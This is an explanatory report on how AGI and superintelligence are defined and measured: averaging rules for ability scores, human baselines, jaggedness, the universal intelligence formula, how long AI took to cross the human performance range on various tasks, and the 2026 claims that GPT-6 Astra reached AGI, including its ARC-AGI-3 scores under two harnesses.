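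These results are from 2025, and the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a great deal since. Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities stood at 150 for GPT-5 and reached about 162 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An overall index can't show which of the ten abilities improved, so GPT-5's profile is useful mainly as a worked example. In October 2025 Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott thought that long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering could probably fix the rest.

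### How the averaging rule changes the result

Adding ten equally weighted scores is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that human abilities depend on one another. Limited working memory holds back a person's reasoning, just as the failure of one essential part can stop a whole machine. Fourati therefore argues that a measure of generality should penalize imbalance between abilities.

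To see how much this matters, write each of GPT-5's scores as a fraction of its maximum: 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. If these are s_1 to s_10, their generalized mean is

M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where the exponent p controls how far high scores can compensate for low ones. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest of the ten scores.

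Fourati also considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. Applying the formula to both sets of scores gives these results:

| Rule | p | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 1 | 57% | 60% |
| Halfway to the geometric mean | 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0% | 49% |
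| Lowest score | −∞ | 0% | 30% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its ten ability scores is zero, however high the other nine are. A modest gain in that one ability raises the ordinary mean by three points and the geometric mean by 54.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, rather than zero, because the calculation replaces any zero score with one millionth. The result depends on this floor, which isn't based on any measurement of GPT-5's memory. A floor of one thousandth would give about 31%, and one billionth about 8%.

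Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid relying on a single exponent. This "coherence" score is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (Fourati uses a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of the published 57, which makes little difference.) The score is much less sensitive to the floor than the geometric mean, but it depends heavily on the range of exponents. GPT-5's mean is close to zero for almost all negative values of p, so starting the range at 0 would nearly double the score and starting it at −3 would halve it. Fourati supports the 24% by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. But percentages on different tests have no common scale, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

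The rules give different figures for how close GPT-5 was to human level, but a machine with full marks in all ten abilities scores 100% under every rule. The choice of rule therefore matters only when someone sets a lower pass mark or wants to measure how far a machine is from human level. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total can mislead. A machine that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

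No averaging rule could suit every purpose. A machine that forgets everything overnight may be excellent at translating single documents but would be poor at managing a year-long project. The ordinary mean describes the machine better for the first job, and the geometric mean describes it better for the second.

### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties and do not combine them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. They exclude speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it separately.

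Their protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and testers should keep them private so that developers cannot train models on them. An independent group should check both the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. The sample should match the adult population demographically, except that everyone has completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. This baseline is easier to beat than the one in "Levels of AGI", which uses skilled adults. For example, a machine could do better at mathematics than 95% of high-school graduates and still be worse than most people who use mathematics in their jobs.

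In the last stage, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms in each faculty. A machine above the median in all ten would probably do well in many ordinary situations, while one below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some. A machine at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

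A machine that scored above the human median in all ten faculties would be better rounded than most of the people it was compared with. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true figure is higher, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about 9% of people would qualify (assuming normally distributed scores).

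The protocol is still a plan, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate with three imaginary systems. They find large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### Measuring how jagged a profile is

A profile shows where a machine is strong or weak, but comparing the unevenness of two machines takes a number. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a jaggedness index. For each task, they take the machine's score x, the average human score μ and the standard deviation σ of the human scores, a measure of how widely people differ. They then calculate

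z = (x − μ) / σ

which is how many standard deviations the machine is above or below the human average. They cut off values above 3 or below −3, so that one enormous lead doesn't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the resulting N values:

J = √(((z_1 − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N)

where z̄ is their average. An index of 0 means that the machine is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task.

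The worked example uses two tests. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, human entrants scored 6.24 out of 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 41%, for a z of −1.02. The index for these two values is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, with z values of 2.29 and 0.47, and was less jagged, with an index of 0.91.

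Part of that smoothing could come from the tests themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the top of the AIME scale, where a perfect score gives a z of only 2.5, so the later model had much more room to improve on the puzzles. The index can't measure mathematical ability beyond the level the competition tests. The example also mixes two human baselines. Both models would look much stronger at mathematics, and so more jagged, if they were compared with ordinary adults instead of competition entrants. Morris and colleagues present the two tests only as an illustration of the method, but anyone using it on a full set of abilities would face the same problems.

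The paper connects jaggedness to AGI by treating a system's level of AGI as a floor under its abilities, with spikes above it. A machine can be at human level on average and still have a pattern of strengths very unlike a human's. The paper predicts that jaggedness will last, but acknowledges that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

### Objections to the human comparison

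Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human" isn't a fixed standard. People differ by culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count or how to combine the results. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition.

In Majumdar's own framework, a system's generality is its average performance on tasks drawn from a specified mix, within a specified budget of time, computing power and other resources. The mix can greatly affect the score. A machine that succeeds at 95% of text tasks and 40% of visual ones scores about 90% on a test that is nine-tenths text and about 68% on one that is half text.

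This is a good argument against saying "human level" without further description. It applies less to Burnell and colleagues, who specify the population and testing conditions and whose protocol would also fix the tasks. A child's reading age is likewise relative to the children of a particular country and period, and teachers still find it useful. But a test can show only that a machine has matched certain people on certain tasks, which is less than most people take "human level" to mean.

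Majumdar adds that people are not general either. They are bad at large-scale arithmetic, for example, and many of their skills suit the environment and culture they grew up in. Morris and colleagues agree in their 2026 paper that humans are jagged, so they compare machines with groups of people and count only departures from the usual human pattern as jaggedness. If most people find one task harder than another, a machine that also does worse on the harder task doesn't count as jagged for that reason.

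Comparing machines with groups doesn't fully answer the objection, because it can set a standard that intelligent individuals fail. A blind history professor would probably score zero for visual processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, the same as GPT-5's. Nobody proposes to grade her this way, but if she is generally intelligent, a zero in one of the ten abilities can't prove that a machine isn't. Fourati's argument is stronger for abilities that nearly everything else depends on. Long-term memory is more likely than vision to be one of these, but the formula treats them alike.

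Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Someone who does well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles, is probably good at abstract reasoning. In 2025, most people outperformed leading models on the puzzles when the models received them as images. Khoja and Hiscott report that when the models received text descriptions of the same puzzles, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and the best models beat most people. The image version had apparently measured how well the models could see. Similarly, when an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, the models did much worse, though the change would hardly matter to a person.

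Testers can detect such problems by presenting one task in several forms, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. They can't as easily tell whether a high score on a mental faculty predicts useful performance in the world. Psychologists have decades of evidence connecting people's test scores with one another, but Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how each faculty in machines relates to real tasks.

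Researchers also disagree about what to test. Suppose a model can't retain anything between sessions, but its harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions) saves notes to a file and looks them up the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, however it remembers. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it, and that a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching if the system can look things up online. Hendrycks and colleagues are more inclined to call the notes a contortion that hides a missing ability. A grader who accepts the notes might raise the memory score above zero, which would sharply increase the geometric mean.

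The choice of abilities also involves values. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling behavior intelligent is partly approving of it, so people with different values can reasonably draw up different lists of abilities. Leaving out physical skills, for instance, ranks mental work above manual work. Testing machines one at a time neglects what groups achieve together. Defining intelligence as only the ability to reach a goal leaves out judgment about whether the goal is worth pursuing.

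Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn against importing the weaknesses of human intelligence testing. The psychologist Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that intelligence had come to mean "what the tests test". Critics have long accused such tests of bias against disabled people and racial minorities. They also point out that correlations between human abilities don't prove a single underlying cause, since other causes could produce the same pattern of scores.

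One response is that a definition only provides a common vocabulary, and nobody has to treat it as the true meaning of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that even a vocabulary directs money and attention towards what it names. GPT-5's average score depends heavily on which abilities are counted. Leaving out speed, as Burnell and colleagues do, raises it from 57% to 60%. Counting only general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning raises it to 90%. Someone who thinks of intelligence mainly as what schools examine could have concluded from the 2025 results that human level was close.

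Researchers make value judgments when they choose which abilities to test and how to weight them, but whether a machine can recall yesterday's conversation is a matter of fact. If they publish the score for each ability, readers can apply their own weights, though not to abilities that nobody tested. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom AI will affect to help choose the abilities, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. An assembly might well add caring for other people, and researchers would then need a test that measures the same thing in a machine as in a nurse.

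## Superhuman level: definitions and the distance from human level

Once a machine has outscored everyone who took a test, its percentile rank can't rise any further, however much better it becomes. Anyone who defines superhuman AI therefore needs another measure, and has to choose which people the machine must beat, by what margin, and what tools those people may use.

The distance from human to superhuman level also depends on how wide the human range is. If the least and most able people are close in ability, AI could pass from the lowest level to the highest in days. On five tasks for which researchers have established dates, AI took between three and 49 years to cross that range.

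### Better than every person, and by how much

The top level in *Levels of AGI* requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, counts as superhuman narrow AI because it does that one task better than the world's top scientists. A system that did a wide range of non-physical tasks better than anyone would be a superintelligence. The rule sets no margin, so a program that narrowly but reliably beat the world chess champion would be superhuman at chess. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, which requires a large margin but doesn't specify how large.

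*Levels of AGI* also counts skills that people lack altogether. A machine that could decode thoughts from brain signals, or communicate with animals by analyzing their calls and movements, would by default outperform all humans at that skill. A superintelligence might therefore have a broader range of abilities than a person as well as higher scores, and a test made up of human tasks would miss the additional abilities.

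In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes three possible forms of superintelligence. EA Forum, a discussion site, gives his definitions in three reference entries, *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a hundred times human speed, it would finish a year's work in under four days. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter.

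In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects. The later definition admits groups of minds, but today's companies and scientific community still don't qualify, presumably because they are among the existing systems that a collective superintelligence would have to surpass.

Speed and quality are hard to separate, because a large enough difference in speed is, for any practical purpose, a difference in what a mind can do. In principle, a cleverer machine might be only a faster one, since a person with enough paper and time could carry out any computer program by hand. But someone who worked through one step per second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which a laptop can do in roughly a second.

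*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that an AGI could take all three forms of superintelligence, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that a sudden jump to superintelligence follows from the definitions. The argument holds only because the paper defines AGI as well above human level. A machine that matched one professional and cost as much to run might one day run faster or in thousands of copies, but its owner would first have to obtain the computers, and how long that takes doesn't depend on how AGI is defined.

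### Tens of thousands of experts with the tools of 2010

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise, because a machine could be better than every individual mathematician and still do worse than a thousand of them working together. It uses "full AGI" for a machine that matches or exceeds top experts in essentially all cognitive tasks, which others would already call superhuman.

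*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, sets the most detailed standard of this kind. It defines AGI as AI that is roughly as intelligent as the median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI has to reliably outperform, on virtually any task, a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on that task alone, with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The ASI has to do this in a year or less, while the experts' work adds up to at least 100,000 person-years.

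The date is there because human performance keeps improving. People with textbooks, computers and search engines can do things their grandparents couldn't, and AI is another such tool. *Levels of AGI* leaves open whether the people in a comparison should have tools, and suggests that it may depend on the task. Someone who wants to know whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the alternative on the road. For superintelligence, however, allowing every tool makes the standard impossible to meet. People could do any task by first building a superintelligence to do it for them, so no machine would ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group of this size with ten years and 2010 technology could not do that. LEAP's definition of AGI fixes human performance at its 2025 level for a similar reason.

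Genewein and colleagues considered a different test, called "human obsolescence". A system would pass if it did as well alone as it did with a large group of people, because the people would then be adding nothing. They rejected this test partly because it could be far harder to pass, since people who work with a powerful AI may still contribute something long after the AI has overtaken people who work without it. They also thought readers might conclude that humans would be obsolete, when humans would still have to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile.

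Chess shows how far apart the two tests can be. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recalls that long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of a human and a computer could still beat either a human or a computer alone. During that time, computers were better than unaided people but would have failed the obsolescence test.

The 2010 standard has its own weakness, because nobody can run it as a test. A judge would have to estimate what an ideally coordinated group could have achieved, but real research fields are full of duplicated work and rivalry. The standard makes clear how much Genewein and colleagues mean by "superintelligence", but two judges could easily disagree about whether a machine had met it.

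### A scale without a human mark

Genewein and colleagues say that they don't need an exact boundary, because they think of intelligence as a continuum. They base this on a formula that two of them, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, had published in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The formula turns an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a single number:

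Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything seen so far and chooses the next action. A program, a person pressing buttons or a coin-flipper would all do.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a chess game, a maze or a sequence of numbers to predict.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
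- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has 1/1,024 of the weight of one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well under this weighting.

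Some agents can be ranked without calculating their scores. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue also scores low, because it earns a high reward only at chess, a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. A very basic learning program, which keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed, scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. By definition, no agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

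In the formula, a human is one more agent π, with a score somewhere between those of the table-keeper and AIXI, and that score has no special status. Legg and Hutter did not know what it would be, but wondered whether it might be fairly low compared with some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human sense organs. If anything special happens at human level, then, the cause has to lie outside the formula, for example in how hard such machines are to build or in what people do with them.

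The formula can't be used as a test, because nobody can compute K. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result, you would have to rule out every shorter program, including those still running, and no general method can determine whether those will ever stop, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out. A practical test could only sample a finite number of environments, an approach that *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops for simple artificial agents.

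Two further problems would remain even if K were known. First, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, which is about a dozen typed characters, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Surgery and diplomacy surely take longer than that to describe, so a machine could go from very bad to very good at both with hardly any change in its score. Second, K depends on the choice of programming language, or reference machine. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages changes K by at most a small constant. But a change of 20 bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice.

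Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. It supports their view that one can speak of more or less general intelligence without referring to humans. It can't be used to measure how far a given machine is from human level, or how far human level is from their level for ASI.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes placing minds on a single scale, and notes that it makes no sense to say intelligence grows exponentially unless it has a linear order. Legg and Hutter's formula produces a linear order, but only by assigning a weight to every environment, and those weights have little to do with what people care about. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes dropping the comparison with humans and measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including tasks outside the human repertoire.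 This avoids the problem of unevenness in existing skills, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

### Are the village idiot and Einstein close together?

The width of the range of human cognitive ability matters because it determines how long AI would spend within that range. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* describes this period as the time between AI capable enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human existence. A wide range would give people years to study and correct systems of roughly their own ability.

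Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the range of human intelligence is tiny. *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two diagrams. The first shows the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein because these are the only minds we deal with. On Yudkowsky's own scale, mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by small genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain has a substantially different design. When Yudkowsky showed his scale at a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off on the right.

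In the Slate Star Codex post, the blogger Scott Alexander spelled out what Yudkowsky's scale implies for AI. Suppose AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. Someone using the everyday scale might then expect it to reach the level of an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, AI could match the average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day.

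In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will cross the range of human intelligence quickly. She compares brains to rocket cars that look almost identical, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because nearly all the design work is already done. A car that an inventor is building from scratch lacks that design work, so it may not soon match the fastest cars even once it can crawl. Much of the variation in human intelligence may similarly come from harmful mutations that damage a shared design. Grace also points out that a dead person's brain is very similar to a living one, yet nobody concluded that machines would soon surpass living people because they had surpassed dead ones.

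This defeats the argument from anatomy, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites differences in performance as evidence that it is. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts grants that training and skills other than intelligence may account for much of this variation.

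The two sides are measuring different things. A third of Putnam entrants score zero, as a mouse would, but that reflects the difficulty of the contest and reveals little about how their minds compare with a mouse's. Anatomy, in turn, is a poor guide to who can prove a theorem. Alexander, who had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, was puzzled by how wide the human range seemed to be and considered several explanations. One was that brains evolved for other purposes and might be able to play chess only by laborious emulation, like a powerful computer that can do arithmetic only through a calculator built out of Minecraft blocks. Another was that humans might be so far beyond other animals that even the differences between humans are large. He found this second idea shocking but couldn't rule it out. He noted that a vast human range would take AI longer to cross, but that intelligence may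 be easy to scale up if evolution covered so much distance so quickly.

For forecasting AI, neither anatomy nor contest scores are as useful as the time that machines have actually taken to cross the range.

### From beginner to champion on five tasks

AI Impacts has estimated these times for several tasks.

| Task | Human beginner level | Top of the comparison | Years | What the top was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
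| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | A rating above any human's |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Level with the world champion |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Victory over the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | Victory over a strong professional |
| Recognizing images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Fewer errors than one trained person |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's match, because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall. It uses Elo ratings, in which a beginner has about 800 points. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, while the highest-rated human, Kasparov, was at 2851. By 2020 the best program was at 3558. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year in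 the 14 years afterward. This comparison is rough because the starting figure for 1957 is an estimate without a clear source, but it shows no sign of a pause or a leap at human level.

The dates at which AI entered and left the human range in draughts are both open to question. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers from a television demonstration that AI reached beginner level in 1956, and gives 1962 as the latest possible date. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer, and it never beat him. In 2007 researchers worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the starting position, which leaves little room for a program to play better than the best humans.

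Go programs took over 30 years to get from beginner to champion level, but the last stretch, from professional to champion, took only months. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. As late as September 2015, according to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the end of AI's crossing of the human range to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Both Yudkowsky and critics of his picture can therefore cite Go as evidence.

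The upper limit of the human range is less certain in the remaining cases. AlphaStar's opponent in 2018 had finished about 13th in that year's professional StarCraft II rankings, and Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that AlphaStar compares less well if it may not issue commands faster than a person can. For image recognition, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used a test in which the player gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. The beginners were five people with a median accuracy of 81%. The expert was the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories, and was wrong 5.1% of the time. Nobody practises this task for a living. If thousands competed at it as they do at chess, the best would probably do better than this annotator, and the crossing would have taken longer than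 three years.

### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

AI has crossed the range of human ability much faster in mathematics than in the games. In September 2023, *Levels of AGI* rated leading chatbots as Emerging in mathematics, which means at best somewhat better than an unskilled person.

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked from the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. Each scored 35 points, enough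 for gold, though some contestants scored higher.

In 2026 AI solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. An OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI also released hundreds of AI-written papers in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. AI produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits on how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

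AI took about two years to get from the level of a gifted teenager in mathematics to the Navier–Stokes proof, and about three from the level of an unskilled adult. The three-year figure counts from 2023, which seems the fairer start for mathematics as a whole because the chatbots of that year could attempt almost any problem a person might type in. The starting point is debatable, because a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems in 1956, though only in one small area of logic. Counting from then makes the crossing about 70 years long, slower than in chess.

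The Navier–Stokes problem also allows a partial comparison with Genewein and colleagues' standard. Between 2010 and 2026, mathematicians had more than ten years to solve it, with technology at least as good as the standard allows, and they did not. But they never worked on it as the coordinated group of tens of thousands that the standard describes, and the standard covers virtually all tasks, not one problem. Solving problems also doesn't show that AI is ahead in every part of a mathematician's work, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. The largest of these results took expensive runs. Genewein and colleagues describe the possibility that, in the coming decade, anyone could repeat them for a few dollars.

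### How long a human-level period might last

The record in board games suggests that machines need decades to get from a beginner's level to a champion's, while the record in mathematics and image recognition suggests about three years. Effort probably explains part of the difference. Small teams and hobbyists did the work for most of the time that computers were crossing this range in Go and StarCraft, whereas some of the world's richest companies have recently backed work on mathematics. The crossing time for a task therefore depends partly on budgets, and the older cases are a poor guide to fields in which those companies now compete.

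The sample of tasks is also skewed. A commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that people organize contests between humans and computers only where either could plausibly win. Nobody dates the crossing in long multiplication, where machines passed the best human calculators almost as soon as engineers built them. Tasks that machines could not attempt had no crossing to record. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to collect more cases but largely gave up on dating them, partly because researchers had often tested programs only against experts, leaving no record of when the programs passed beginners. Many abilities that matter in ordinary jobs also lack an agreed scale. *Superhuman isn't well specified* cites persuasion and the soft skills that a remote worker needs.

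There are reasons to expect AI to cross the human range of general ability faster than it did in these tasks, and reasons to expect it to take longer. AI Impacts suggests that training may matter less for general intelligence than for board games. The gap between a chess champion and a beginner is partly due to the champion's thousands of hours of study. If raw ability varies less than trained skill, AI could cross its range faster than it crossed the range in chess. But progress in mathematics may be unusually quick, because a computer can check formal proofs and so give a machine endless reliable practice. A machine learning to run a school gets far less feedback, and that feedback is slow and ambiguous.

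The biggest difference is that general ability consists of many tasks, and machines don't cross the human range on all of them at once. In 2017, self-driving cars seemed to Alexander to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. They reacted faster than any person and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or animals on the road, so their average fell inside the human range even though each separate skill was above or below it. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, AI takes three years to cross the human range on each, and the crossings begin one year apart. The first begins in year 0 and the last ends in year 12, so AI takes 12 years to cross the range on the whole job, four times as long as on any single task. If one improved model advances on all ten tasks at once, as general-purpose models have often done since 2023, the 12 years shrink towards three.

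## How claims that AI has reached human level are judged

Machines overtake people on different tasks at different times, so people have to judge any claim that AI has reached human level overall. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

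Neither of them named a definition or a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Brockman called AGI "blurry" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

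### Astra against the proposed tests

No test of AGI is generally accepted, so the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests. The oldest is Turing's imitation game. Another, the Lovelace Test, requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. For both, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. That evidence may well apply to Astra too, since GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025 and Astra is a much later model.

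Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several of the other abilities that the proposals cover. They include those measured by the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and by benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. A model that only operates computers can't attempt these tests. That counts against it under the definition of HLMI, which includes physical work, but not under LEAP's definition of AGI.

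The AGI Society also quotes seven scores that do belong to Astra. Two are close to the maximum, at 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The other five range from 41.4% on a test of automating office workflows to 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. Without human scores on the same tasks, readers can't tell from those five whether Astra is above or below human level.

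OpenAI's most impressive result that month was the Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI, an internal system stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could check. Someone could reasonably cite the proof as evidence that OpenAI has built a system at or above human level, but it is weak evidence that Astra is such a system.

### One model, two scores

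Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 attracted the most attention. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes it in detail. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each game in the benchmark puts the player in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it.

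ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

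The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. A run with the Provider Adapter cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness.

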